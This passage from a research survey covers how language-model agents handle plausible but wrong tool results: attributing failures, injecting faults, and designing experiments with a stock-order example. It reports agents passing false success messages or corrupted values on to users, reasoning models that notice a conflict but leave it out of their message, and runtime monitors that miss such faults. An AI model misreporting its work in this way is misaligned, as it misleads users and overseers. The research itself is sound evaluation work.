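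This definition depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, whereas Wang and colleagues' origin depends on when the state first became wrong. In 37 of the 88 runs, this origin came before the human label, by a median of 3 steps. Usually the plan already contained the wrong assumption, and the agents acted on it at the decisive step. In 11 runs the origin came after the label. On inspection, most of these labels marked a real error that the agents later repaired, while a different error caused the failure.

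Read literally, the definition of a decisive step can pick out a step that nobody would call a mistake. In the stock order, the agent would have ordered the right amount if it had checked the stock at step 1, before the database slowed down, so step 1 could count as decisive. Annotators avoid such answers by considering only steps at which the agent went wrong. Rahman and colleagues explicitly count a decision as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any path that could still solve the task. They do not judge what a tool returned.

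The table applies each definition to the stock order. The answers are interpretations of the definitions, because the run is invented and no annotator has labelled it.

| Definition | Step it would mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Origin (Wang and colleagues) | 3 | The agent's state first becomes wrong |
| Decisive step (Who&When) | 1 if read literally, otherwise unclear | An earlier reading would have been correct |
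| Decisive error (Zhao and colleagues) | Probably 21 | The agent first acts on an unchecked figure |
| First mistake (Rahman and colleagues) | None | The agent had no reason to doubt 140 |

When labels judge only the agent's decisions, a run that fails because of a plausible but wrong tool result may have no first mistake. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43 percent of failed runs, and they describe these failures as building up gradually. Some could also have begun with a bad tool result that the agent had no reason to question, but such labels cannot distinguish the two kinds of failure.

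### How well can software find the origin?

Reading logs by hand is slow, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. Wang, Xie and Huo built a test set called RootSE from 102 failed runs in which an agent had tried to fix or extend a real software project. Two annotators marked the earliest decisive step in each run. To test the labels, they took 30 runs, replaced the marked step with a corrected one and let the agent continue. All 30 runs then succeeded. Some might have succeeded without the correction, so restarting the same runs unchanged would have been a useful comparison. Luck alone is unlikely to explain all 30 successes, but an expert's correction also gives the agent a strong hint, and correcting a later step might have worked too.

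The diagnostic program TrajAudit first gives a language model the failing test and asks for a preliminary diagnosis. It then hides most of what the agent's tools returned and lets the model open any hidden result. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, TrajAudit identified the exact step where the error began in 52.0 percent of runs and came within three steps in 65.7 percent. The same model found the exact step in 24.5 percent of runs when it read the whole log in one pass.

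Fan et al. and Rahman et al. each tested general-purpose models on their own labelled runs. Exact accuracy fell as runs became longer, but the kind of task also changed.

| Test set | Mean steps per run | Best exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, tool-using agents | About 3 to 16 | 65.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues, bioinformatics | 10 | 63.2% |
| Rahman and colleagues, software repair | 28 | 26.8% |
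| Rahman and colleagues, terminal tasks | 33 | 32.3% |
| Wang, Xie and Huo, software projects | 52 | 55.9% |

The first figure makes the models look better than they are, because many of Fan and colleagues' runs contain no error and a model scores a point on those for flagging nothing. The last figure comes from TrajAudit with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the failing test and the choice of runs also raise it. Wang, Xie and Huo started with 500 runs and kept only those with exactly one failing test, which are the most likely to have a single origin.

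The best model Fan and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6 percent of individual steps correctly but located the first error in only 65.8 percent of runs. Once a run has gone wrong, many later steps look wrong too, and recognising them is easier than finding the step that caused them.

Judging whether a run failed at all seems easier still, but the scores need to be compared with a baseline. Rahman and colleagues report a best F1 score of 88.2 percent on terminal tasks, where F1 combines precision (the share of flagged runs that really failed) with recall (the share of failed runs that the model flagged). Since 541 of the 721 terminal runs had failed, a program that flagged every run would score 85.7 percent. On software repair, the best model scored 69.9 percent, and flagging every run would score 67.5. The best model clearly beat this baseline only on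 the bioinformatics runs, where it scored 80.0 percent and flagging every run would score 54.3.

### Why the guesses come too late

When TrajAudit picked the wrong step, its choice came after the true one in 81 percent of cases, with an average delay of 14.5 steps. It picked the right step in only 19 to 26 percent of runs, depending on the model behind it, when the error lay in the first fifth of the run, compared with 54 to 57 percent when the error lay near the middle. Wang, Xie and Huo explain that an early error leaves no contrast between correct and faulty work. If the agent misunderstands the task at the outset, all its later steps follow from the misunderstanding, and the model tends to pick the step where the consequences become visible in the code.

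This is a serious limitation for latent errors, because more than half of the origins in Wang and colleagues' data lie in the first fifth of the run. Silent faults may be even harder for TrajAudit, which hides a tool result unless it contains a code change or a word such as "error", "fail" or "exception". A result giving a stock level of 140 would stay hidden unless the model chose to open it, and in the experiments the model opened about a fifth of the hidden results.

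Rahman and colleagues instead trained a small open model with 4 billion parameters. They first showed it step-by-step analyses of 1,904 labelled runs, then had it write its own analyses and rewarded those whose verdicts matched the human labels. Because most steps in a run are correct, the reward had to avoid favouring a model that approved everything. Averaging the accuracy on correct steps and the accuracy on incorrect steps would have given such a model half marks. They multiplied the two accuracies, so that approving everything earns nothing for finding the mistake.

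The trained model, Scout, reportedly finds first mistakes better than much larger general-purpose models, including in bioinformatics, which it never saw in training. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each task, success on Terminal-Bench rose from 81.8 to 90.2 percent, or seven or eight more tasks out of 89. On 500 software-repair tasks it rose from 75.6 to 78.0 percent. These gains show that Scout can tell better attempts from worse ones, but it could do that without knowing where the worse ones went wrong. They don't show whether labels for individual steps also help to train the agents themselves.

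All these methods work on finished runs. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model could detect errors during a run by showing Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginning of a log and asking whether the run was already past lock-in. Its alarms were correct 82 percent of the time, but it caught at most 28.8 percent of the runs that were past that point. It flagged fewer than 9 percent of runs before lock-in. Giving the monitor the task's requirements as well as its name raised the share it caught from 18.2 to 28.8 percent, and from 3 to 22 percent for errors in which the agent had ignored a requirement. In the stock order, the requirements would not have helped before step 21. Until then the agent had broken no requirement and taken no wrong action, so a monitor could have discovered the error only by querying the stock database itself.

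## What do agents do when a tool returns a wrong result that looks right?

Failed runs contain too few wrong tool results to show how agents respond to them, so researchers insert wrong results and record whether the agent notices and whether it still completes the task correctly.

In an early experiment, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave language models a deliberately faulty calculator, among other tools, and asked them to accept or reject its answers. The models often accepted wrong answers that came without an error signal, though a short disclaimer in the prompt improved detection. An agent carrying out a plan has to notice wrong results without being asked to check them, and the 2026 studies test whether it does.

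### How often agents notice

Kraishan drew 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose longer tasks run on simulated services such as a file system, a travel agency and a trading platform. In each task a user makes a series of requests, with a median of five per task. Kraishan tested three pairs of models, one each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it acts, and its non-reasoning counterpart.

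Each model attempted every task twice under each of five conditions: no fault, a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, and silent corruption, which changes a result's content but keeps its form. The two Claude models then repeated the whole set with an extra line in the prompt, for a total of 1,920 trials.

Kraishan used a language model to judge whether an agent had noticed a problem. The model was given one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, but not whether the trial contained a fault. Kraishan also labelled 100 trials by hand, and the two sets of labels agreed on 85.9 percent of the 92 trials that had both (kappa 0.69). A finer labelling scheme, meant to identify agents that noticed something odd but explained it away, reached a kappa of only 0.47, so Kraishan based no claims on it.

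| Condition | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 306 | 26.8% |
| Silent corruption | 374 | 58.8% |
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% |

Agents noticed 91.3 percent of the explicit faults overall. The rates for the three kinds were within a percentage point of each other, even though the kinds call for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and pay much less attention to the content of a result.

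The rate for silent corruption overstates how often agents noticed the fault, because they also reported problems in 26.8 percent of the trials with no fault. If they raise such unrelated complaints equally often after a corrupted result, they noticed only about 44 percent of the corruptions. The rate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 45.7 to 71.2 percent, because it is based on 24 tasks.

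Agents sometimes miss a corrupted value through no fault of their own, because it contradicts nothing they have seen, like the figure of 140 in the stock order. Other corrupted values can be spotted, such as a fuel level larger than the tank or a list that is shorter than it was a moment ago. Kraishan's results do not separate the two kinds, so the 58.8 percent reflects both how alert the agents were and how often the corruption left a clue.

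Agents sometimes miss visible clues that a result is wrong. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) asked five agents for India's current population and replaced the tool's 2024 figure with the 2011 census figure. The result included the year, but three of the agents presented the old figure as current. All five did worse on 40 scenarios with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results than on 40 with timeouts and other tool errors. The best agent passed 29 of the first 40 and the worst passed 13. Mazumder and Lia wrote the scenarios themselves and describe the finding as a hypothesis.

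### Reasoning models and a reminder to check

In Kraishan's 450 matched pairs of trials, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally often. The difference in noticing was clear only for the Qwen pair, where it was 16.6 points. The DeepSeek comparison is weak because the reasoning model often wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

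Part of the gap may also come from the measurement. An agent that noticed a problem but did not mention it was counted as not noticing, and a reasoning model might notice a problem in its reasoning but leave it out of its message. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) provides evidence that this can happen. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88 to 96 percent of the runs in which they adopted corrupted output from a code tool. In 64 to 73 percent of those runs, the reasoning even included the correct value. So an agent's silence is weak evidence that it noticed nothing, and an agent that notices a conflict may not act on it.

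The extra line in Kraishan's prompt told the two Claude models to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected, but it had no measurable effect. The models noticed 60.6 percent of silent faults without the line and 59.6 percent with it. This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' experiment, where the disclaimer helped. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction loses its effect when the agent is busy with a plan, whereas the earlier models had only a single output to judge. The standard prompt may also have counteracted the reminder, because it told agents to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly. The experiment tested only one model family and one wording, so it doesn't show that such prompts fail in general.

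### Values read and values written

Kraishan also compared the final state of the simulated services with their state after a clean run by the same model on the same task. Two clean runs matched 63.3 percent of the time. Runs with silent corruption matched a clean run 60.4 percent of the time, which is within ordinary variation. Only the missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9 percent.

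Surprisingly, the final states hardly changed even though agents missed many of the wrong values. A wrong value changes the final state only when the agent uses it in an action that writes data. Suppose the manager in the stock example had only asked how many units were left. The agent would have wrongly answered 140, but the database would still list 410, so a comparison of final states would find no error. If the agent instead orders 360 units because of the same figure, the mistake appears in the order records and the comparison detects it.

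Kraishan corrupted the results the tool returned but not its records, so the corruption could change the final state only through the agent's later actions. Even when the final state was unchanged, the wrong values could do harm, because some agents passed them on to the user.

The measure is also noisy. About 27 percent of trials ended at the limit of 15 tool calls, and with a baseline of 63.3 percent, 24 tasks are too few to detect a small effect. For the same reasons, the experiment provides little evidence about whether noticing a fault helps. Agents that noticed a fault reached the expected state in 55.6 percent of trials and agents that didn't in 55.7 percent, but this comparison mixes different faults. Among trials with the same kind of fault, noticing was associated with better recovery, though the link weakened once Kraishan also controlled for the model.

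Tests of whether an agent completed its task can miss the harm from a wrong tool result. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) ran an experiment with faults copied from production incidents. Corrupted values spread to later steps in roughly one in five of the episodes where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those episodes still passed. Some of these errors may have been masked, and others may have done damage that the test did not check for.

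### One wrong argument

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) checked the values in the agent's answer as well as the final state of the records. The agents used simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools, most of which always return the same result for the same request. Gurram could therefore recompute the right result for a task and score each run with a program, the validator, instead of a language model. A run counted as correct only if the agent called the right tools with the right arguments, left the records in the right state and reported values that the correct results supported.

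After the agent wrote its first tool call, Gurram's software replaced one argument with a plausible wrong one, such as Manchester for London, and then executed the call. The tool returned a correct result for the altered call. Unlike a corrupted result, this result may reveal the error by naming the wrong city or patient. In both cases, though, the agent receives a well-formed result that does not fit its request, with no error message.

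Gurram paired each run that had the fault with a run of the same model on the same task without it. Across 1,085 pairs from seven models, the error rate was 52.4 percent without the fault and 74.5 percent with it. Gurram estimates the effect at 22.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 18.4 to 25.5.

In many pairs the fault never took effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 runs with the fault. It usually wrote a tool call and a final answer together, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. A wrong argument does no harm if the call never runs, so the fault appeared to have almost no effect on this model. Gurram therefore also looked at the 376 pairs in which the run with the fault executed at least one call and no call failed validation. In this group the error rate rose by 44.7 points, from 26.3 to 71.0 percent. Agents solved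 277 of these tasks without the fault and failed 186 of those 277 with it. Because the group was selected by what happened after the injection, the larger figure describes cases where the altered call went through and is not a clean estimate of the fault's causal effect.

The validator counts more than false answers as errors. In total, 286 pairs were correct without the fault and wrong with it. In 157 of them, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. In 22 of those 157, the answer passed the check on its values, so the run failed only because of the altered call. In another 39 pairs the agent refused to answer, which may be sensible when a result does not fit the request. Removing the 22 and the 39 pairs would still leave most of the effect, about 16 points.

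### Why language-model judges missed the effect

Gurram scored the same pairs in two other ways. Three language models compared each answer with the benchmark's reference answer, and by majority verdict the effect was 2.5 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Under a simple rule that looked for the reference's words in the answer, the fault reduced errors by 3.2 points.

Neither method had the right answer to compare with. The benchmark's references describe the task in phrases such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai" without giving the temperature, so an answer with the wrong temperature fits them as well as one with the right temperature. The judges also marked about two thirds of answers wrong whether or not the run contained a fault, so few answers could change from right to wrong.

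People did no better with the same references. Three annotators agreed closely on 100 runs (kappa 0.88), which shows that they applied the same standard, but that standard was wrong. Their majority verdict differed from the validator's on 18 of the 85 runs that the validator could check. The recomputed results supported the validator in 16 of these cases and the annotators in none, and the other two were ambiguous.

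Studies scored by language-model judges can therefore greatly understate the harm that silent faults do. A silent fault leads to an answer that looks right, and a judge without the correct value can assess little beyond how the answer looks. If such a study finds that wrong tool results barely affect agents, the judge may have missed the effect. The problem is smaller when the judge has the correct value or an easier question to answer. For example, Kraishan's labelling model only had to decide whether an agent had reacted to a result, and Kraishan tested its labels against hand coding.

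*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* reports that a judge's score for task completion fell by 60 percent under faults modelled on public bug reports. This drop is weak evidence about silent faults, because explicit errors made up 71.2 percent of the mix and silently wrong content only 19.1 percent. The judge's scores also need care, since in one run with faults the judge gave 9.3 out of 10 for completion to an agent that did every unit conversion from memory.

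Gurram also tested a monitor, a program that reads the log and withholds the agent's answer after a second tool error in a run, or when the answer contains a number that no tool returned. For GPT-4o mini, the monitor reduced the share of tasks answered wrongly from 55.8 to 32.8 percent, as scored by the word-matching rule. But it withheld a third of all answers, and withholding that many at random would have reduced the share to 37.1 percent. When Gurram scored the same runs with the validator, the monitor did worse than random withholding.

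The monitor did not help detect wrong arguments. Its error rule fired in 3.2 percent of 374 runs with an injected argument and in 3.5 percent of runs of the same tasks without one. An altered call produces no error, and a number the agent copies from its result comes from a tool, so neither rule detects the fault. Other outside checks compare a result with an independent source, so they do not have this limitation.

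### Wrong results that common sense could catch

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks using 270 simulated tools. A language model wrote the corrupted tool results, with instructions to make each one detectable through common sense or basic logic, without outside information. For example, a tool might return Tokyo's weather when asked about Beijing, or confirm a booking without giving a booking number. An agent should therefore have all the information it needs to detect the error as soon as the result arrives.

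Each fault is either explicit or implicit (silent), and either transient or permanent, which makes four kinds. A transient fault affects only the first call to the tool, while a permanent one affects every call. The table gives average recovery rates for nine models that were warned in the prompt that tools might fail.

| Fault | What the tool returns | Valid recovery | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
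| Explicit, transient | An error, once | Call it again | 81.4% |
| Explicit, permanent | An error every time | Use another route, or stop if there is none | 38.1% |
| Implicit, transient | Wrong content, once | Call it again | 27.7% |
| Implicit, permanent | Wrong content every time | Use another route, or stop if there is none | 17.6% |

The recovery rate covers only runs in which the agent encountered the fault, and a run can count as a recovery even if the agent later fails the task for another reason. On average, the recovery rate was 37 percentage points lower for implicit faults than for explicit ones. The gap was 54 points for transient faults and 21 for permanent ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to a floor effect, since agents rarely recovered from permanent faults even when they were explicit.

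Corruption damaged task results far more here than in Kraishan's experiment. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 percent of tasks when no faults were injected and under 6 percent when there was an implicit transient fault. The benchmark's design explains much of this difference. Zhu and colleagues corrupted the fields that later tools need, so an agent could rarely do the task properly without replacing the wrong value. Kraishan's corruptions could affect values that the agent only had to report or did not need at all.

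The warning in the prompt also had a clear effect, unlike Kraishan's reminder. It told agents to consider whether a result was coherent and its values reasonable, and to stop and report the problem if no tool could complete a step. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recovery rate for implicit transient faults rose from 8 to 55 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5 to 30 percent. For permanent faults, some of the improvement may come from telling agents they could stop, because the scoring rewards stopping when no alternative exists. That cannot explain much of the gain for transient faults, where a second call would have worked.

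The results may differ because a warning to check helps only when the corrupted output contains visible signs of error, which ToolMaze was designed to include. The two experiments also used different models and wording, so a direct test would need to give the same agents both kinds of corruption. Even with the warning, agents sometimes recognised the corruption and carried on. In one case Zhu and colleagues describe, a model identified a result as corrupt but still called the next tool when it should have stopped.

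### Have newer models closed the gap?

Most of the models that Kraishan and Gurram tested date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also accept wrong results. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports tests of three GPT-5.6 models on tasks whose answer is a count. With no added protection, the three models gave a wrong count in 59.0 to 89.4 percent of runs with a silent fault, compared with an average of 74.0 percent for seven open models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest error rate of the three in these runs, although it was the most accurate in clean runs, at 98.6 percent.

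Skill at the task may even make things worse. An agent that counts accurately will get the wrong total from wrong data, whereas a weaker one may fail in other ways. In a related result, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size among six open models was associated with a gain of about 18 points in success without faults but only about 5 points in recovery from faults. Six models that differ in many other ways are too few to establish a general law, but the comparison gives no reason to expect larger models to solve the problem without specific training.

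### Early faults in short tasks

Faults had little room to surface late in these experiments. Kraishan introduced corruptions at a median of step 2, in tasks whose reference solutions had a median of seven calls. Gurram always altered the first call. ToolMaze's shortest solutions averaged between 5 and 11 calls, depending on the type of task, and many steps used the result of the step before.

In *When Tools Lie* (2026), a study of agents solving mathematics problems, 213 of 221 corruptions affected the first tool call. Accuracy fell from 100 to 72.4 percent for the smaller Claude model, Haiku, and to 81.5 percent for the larger Sonnet. Agents explicitly detected none of the eight later corruptions but answered correctly in all eight cases. Those cases came from only two problems, which is too little evidence to say whether a later fault is harder to notice or does more damage.

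None of these studies controls when the agent first uses the wrong value, so the results mainly show what agents do when a wrong value arrives. Agents often accept the value, and it becomes a latent error.

Kraishan's measure of noticing cannot show what happens while the error is latent, because the labelling model was given only what the agent wrote immediately after the result. An agent that accepted a wrong figure at step 2 and questioned it at step 9 would count as never having noticed. To measure the effect of delay, an experiment would have to keep the wrong value the same, vary the step at which the agent first needs it, and control when any counterevidence appears.

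## How can an experiment inject a fault that matters only later?

An experimenter who wants a wrong value to do harm late must know in advance when the agent will use it. The usual triggers for injected faults determine only when the fault occurs. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026), for example, starts a fault when the agent calls a chosen tool, at the nth call, when the arguments match a pattern, or by a seeded random draw. The agent may then use the result at the next step, twenty steps later or never.

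The procedure below is a synthesis. It combines methods from several studies, none of which used all of it.

1. Record a clean run of a task that the agent can solve.
2. For each tool result, trace which later messages and actions depend on it.
3. Choose a value that the agent reads early and first uses late.
4. Replace it with a wrong value of the same type, so that a number stays a plausible number.
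5. Confirm that some normal action would reveal the true value before the first use.
6. Return to the moment of the reading and let the agent continue from there many times, with the fault and without it.
7. Log the steps at which the wrong value arrives, counterevidence arrives, the agent first uses the value, the run fails and somebody detects the error.

### Finding a value that the agent needs late

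Searching the log for a value can miss places where the agent used it. When the agent in the stock example correctly orders 90 units, the order depends on the figure 410 but doesn't contain it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for fault-injection tests, therefore defines a use as any message, tool call or handoff whose content depends on the fact or on a figure derived from it. A call that only looks up the fact doesn't count as a use.

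Re-executing a recorded run does not reveal this kind of dependence. *VERSE* (2026) re-executed selected steps of recorded coding runs in a fresh copy of the environment, and accepted a shortened version of a successful run only if it still solved the task. This identifies the edits and commands a result needs, but if we deleted the stock reading from such a replay, the recorded order for 90 units would still go through. To find out what the agent does with a reading, the experimenter has to change it, let the model choose its actions again, and see which actions change.

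The number of steps between reading a value and first using it is its dependency distance. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026) defines a similar measure for robots, the "information gap", as the interval between the last moment a cue is available and the phase in which the robot must act on it. The robot can no longer see the cue during the gap, whereas a language-model agent may still have the figure in its context, depending on the harness. *From Interaction to Capability* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, reports that ten steps after agents had collected values, the current screen or recent text still contained only 57.6 percent of them, while a separate record of the task's progress contained 95.1 percent. If the harness drops old results, a long delay may force the agent to read the source again, which could expose the fault. If the harness keeps a summary, the wrong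 figure may survive without a record of its source.

The wording of a corrupted step should also not reveal the fault. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined Who&When Pro, a dataset of runs with injected errors. A simple classifier that read each step in isolation, using little more than word frequencies, found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent system. Its accuracy fell to 21.2 percent without the agent's written reasoning. Changing one figure in a tool result and letting the agent write its own text avoids this problem, though a bizarre figure could still stand out.

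For step 5, He and colleagues require an actual continuation of the corrupted run in which the truth appears before the first use. The agent must be able to produce this continuation with its own permissions and the information it already has. A clean run cannot serve as proof because it contains no wrong value to contradict. The counterevidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty one, concern the same item at the same point in time, and be unaffected by the injected fault. It must also be enough to contradict the wrong value without relying on knowledge that only the experimenter has. Where they found no such continuation, they left the case unresolved, because failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

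### Replaying with and without the fault

*ReplayRCA* (2026) restores an earlier moment by re-executing the recorded actions and checking that every observation matches the original byte for byte. Loading a saved copy of the environment avoids re-executing the actions, but the copy may be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested for this problem with a fixed program in place of a language model, so that any difference had to come from the environment. The tools failed at random, in 5 percent of calls in one condition and 20 percent in the other.

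The restored copies were identical and behaved the same as one another in all 24 states tested, but they diverged from the original run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one. The saved copy did not include the position in the random sequence that determined which calls would fail. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, all 24 states matched. The final scores were the same throughout, so comparing only the scores would not have revealed the problem. An experiment on delay is more vulnerable to this problem, because a stray tool error could postpone the first use or prompt the agent to read the source again.

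An experiment needs a separate control for the model's own randomness. *MASIF* (2026) describes restoring failed runs of multi-agent systems and letting them continue without correction. In one of seven configurations, which worked on mathematics problems, 42.1 percent of the failed runs then succeeded. The original recorded run is therefore a poor comparison for a corrupted run.

Where the replay starts also matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish the effect of what the agent sees from the total effect of an event, which includes any changes to the world. Restarting the stock run at step 3 with the true figure would show the total effect of the wrong figure. Restarting it at step 23 with 140 changed to 410 would leave the 360-unit order in place, so it would show only how the agent deals with a mistake it has already made.

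### The stock order as an experiment

In the clean version of the stock run, the tool returns 410 at step 3 and the agent first uses the figure at step 21, so the dependency distance is 18 steps. The experimenter changes 410 to 140 in the tool's reply and leaves the database unchanged. In a trial continuation, the agent calls the tool again at step 4 and gets 410, which shows that it can find the correct figure before step 21.

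He and colleagues use four symbols for the events to log. *T*<sub>F</sub> is the step at which the faulty result reaches the agent, and *T*<sub>E</sub> is the step by which enough counterevidence has entered the agent's context. *T*<sub>S</sub> is the first use of the affected fact after the fault, whether right or wrong. *T*<sub>U</sub> is the first faulty reliance, meaning the first use that treats the wrong value as true. A run with at least one faulty reliance has adopted the fault. The table adds failure and detection, and compares the original story with a run in which the agent happens to read the stock again at step 12 and uses the newer figure.

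| Event | No second reading | Second reading at step 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value arrives (*T*<sub>F</sub>) | 3 | 3 |
| Counterevidence arrives (*T*<sub>E</sub>) | 30 | 12 |
| First use (*T*<sub>S</sub>) | 21 | 21 |
| First faulty reliance (*T*<sub>U</sub>) | 21 | None |
| Failure | 22 | None |
| Detection | 30 | 12, if the agent remarks on the difference |

The warehouse's refusal at step 30 counts as counterevidence because it mentions 770 units. The agent ordered 360, so there must already have been 410.

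The first use and the first faulty reliance can happen at different steps. Suppose the agent writes at step 10 that the database shows 140 units and that it will confirm this before ordering. That message depends on the figure, so *T*<sub>S</sub> is 10, but the agent does not yet treat the figure as true. If the agent forgets to confirm the figure and uses it to calculate the order at step 21, *T*<sub>U</sub> is 21.

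Counterevidence can arrive before the first use (*T*<sub>E</sub> < *T*<sub>S</sub>), after it (*T*<sub>S</sub> < *T*<sub>E</sub> < ∞), or never during the run (*T*<sub>E</sub> = ∞). In the original story, it arrives late. If the run had ended at step 25, it would have been absent, although the agent could have obtained it at any time.

### When the agent changes the schedule

The delay of 18 steps is only planned, because the agent makes its own choices after the injection and the wrong figure may influence them. A stock of 140 looks more urgent than one of 410, so the agent might place the order at step 5 and compare suppliers afterwards, cutting the delay to 2 steps. It might also hand the reorder to a colleague, or decide that none is necessary, and never use the figure in an order.

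He and colleagues saw this variation even when they kept the fault and the model the same. In 11 of the 89 combinations of case and model that they ran repeatedly, counterevidence came before the first use of the affected fact in some repetitions and after it in others. In 5 of 96 runs with one type of fault, the agent never used the affected fact.

Discarding runs in which the agent acted early could bias the result, because these may be the runs in which the wrong figure looked most alarming. Comparing runs by their planned delay, and reporting the actual delays too, is safer. A better design lets something outside the agent's control determine when the agent needs the value. For example, a simulated manager could mention the reorder only after the agent has finished the supplier comparison. The agent could still check the stock again before then, but it would have no reason to calculate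 an order.

### What a second reading returns

An agent that reads the stock only once can't tell a transient fault from a persistent one (called permanent in ToolMaze). If it reads again under the transient fault, it gets 410 and has to decide between two figures. Under the persistent fault it gets 140 again, so its check appears to confirm the error. Only an independent source, such as a count by the warehouse staff, could then correct it. A test with a persistent fault and no such source would penalise agents for checking, since checking uses steps and gains nothing.

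In paired runs, He and colleagues altered the authoritative record to match the false claim, so that checking the record would confirm the claim. Adoption of the claim rose from 47 of 56 runs to all 56 for one type of fault, and from 22 of 25 to all 25 for another.

Even when a fault is transient, a different second reading is not always evidence that the first was wrong. Somebody may have delivered 270 units between steps 3 and 12, and then both figures were right when the agent read them. Before treating the new figure as evidence against the first, the experimenter has to keep the true stock level constant or give the agent a way to see that nothing has changed.

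A fault can also last for only part of a task. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), a study of when agents stop consulting an unhelpful source, the source failed throughout, recovered after one to three results, or began to fail at the third. The late start separates the effect of consecutive failures from the effect of elapsed time. The same schedule would show whether an agent checks a tool's readings less after receiving several good ones.

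### SSCBench: when the counterevidence arrived

He and colleagues built their cases on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. They prepared 120 cases, 30 for each of four faults, and tested five models, giving each model only the cases it had first solved without a fault. Three models attempted each case three times and the other two attempted each case once, for a total of 1,191 runs with an injected fault. The fault took effect in all but two runs. The table covers the first attempt at each case.

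| Fault | Where the counterevidence is | Arrived before / after / never | Runs that adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return date moved earlier | In the same result: the outbound flight | 149 / 0 / 0 | 149 of 149 |
| Payment category changed | In the same result: the payment identifier | 150 / 0 / 0 | 89 of 150 |
| Ordered item's option swapped | In the product record, once matched to the item | 40 / 49 / 2 | 47 of 58 |
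| Update suppressed but reported as successful | In a fresh reading of the reservation | 57 / 27 / 57 | 101 of 141 |

The adoption figure for swapped options leaves out control cases, and the arrival counts for suppressed updates are sums of the results for each model.

The first row clearly shows agents ignoring evidence. The altered date conflicted with the outbound flight in the same tool result, but the agent still relied on that date in every run. The payment fault is a less clear example, because the agent can recognize that the identifier contradicts the category only if it has learned how the two are related.

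For swapped options, the agent adopted the fault in 15 of 25 runs when counterevidence came before first use, and in 32 of 33 when it came after. The gap was similar under a stricter rule for admitting cases, at 6 of 13 runs against 16 of 16. He and colleagues treat these comparisons as descriptive because the agent decides when to look something up. An agent that looks early may differ in other ways from one that looks late.

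### Ignored evidence and evidence never seen

In the suppressed-update test, a customer asks for a change to a flight booking. The tool reports success, but the booking doesn't change. The agent gets the same message as in a clean run, so until it reads the booking again, it has no reason to behave differently and may tell the customer that the flight has changed.

Of the 141 runs, 101 (72 percent) adopted the false success message. Counterevidence arrived before first use in 17 of these, afterwards in 27, and never in 57. All 84 runs without counterevidence before first use adopted the message, compared with 17 of the 57 runs that had it (30 percent). The overall adoption rate depends on how many runs fall into each group, so it would change if agents read bookings back more often, even if they handled contradictions no better.

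The agent ignored the evidence in at most the 17 runs. In the 57 runs, it could have read the booking again but did not, so it never saw the evidence. In the other 27 runs, it looked only after it had told the customer or taken some other action based on the false report. Ignoring evidence and never looking for it call for different remedies. An agent that disregards a contradiction in its context needs to respond to it better, and more checking would not help. An agent that never looks may handle contradictions well, so a training exercise with visible contradictions might not change its behaviour.

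| Model | Runs | Before first use | After first use | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |

The models differed widely in whether and when they saw the counterevidence. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both adopted the fault every time, but V4 Pro never read the booking again and Terra usually read it too late. GPT-5.6 Luna always read it in time and adopted the fault once. At least 13 of the 17 runs that went against available evidence came from DeepSeek Flash, so the test shows little about how the other four models treat a contradiction.

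The interface also contributed to Luna's good record. In 115 matched pairs of runs with four of the models, He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation. Without the cue, rereads fell from 61 to 18 of 115 runs, and runs with counterevidence before first use fell from 54 to none. Adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115. Because the researchers controlled whether the cue was present, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of agents that happened to check with agents that did not. It suggests that much of the checking was a response to the cue, so an agent that checks in one system might not check in another.

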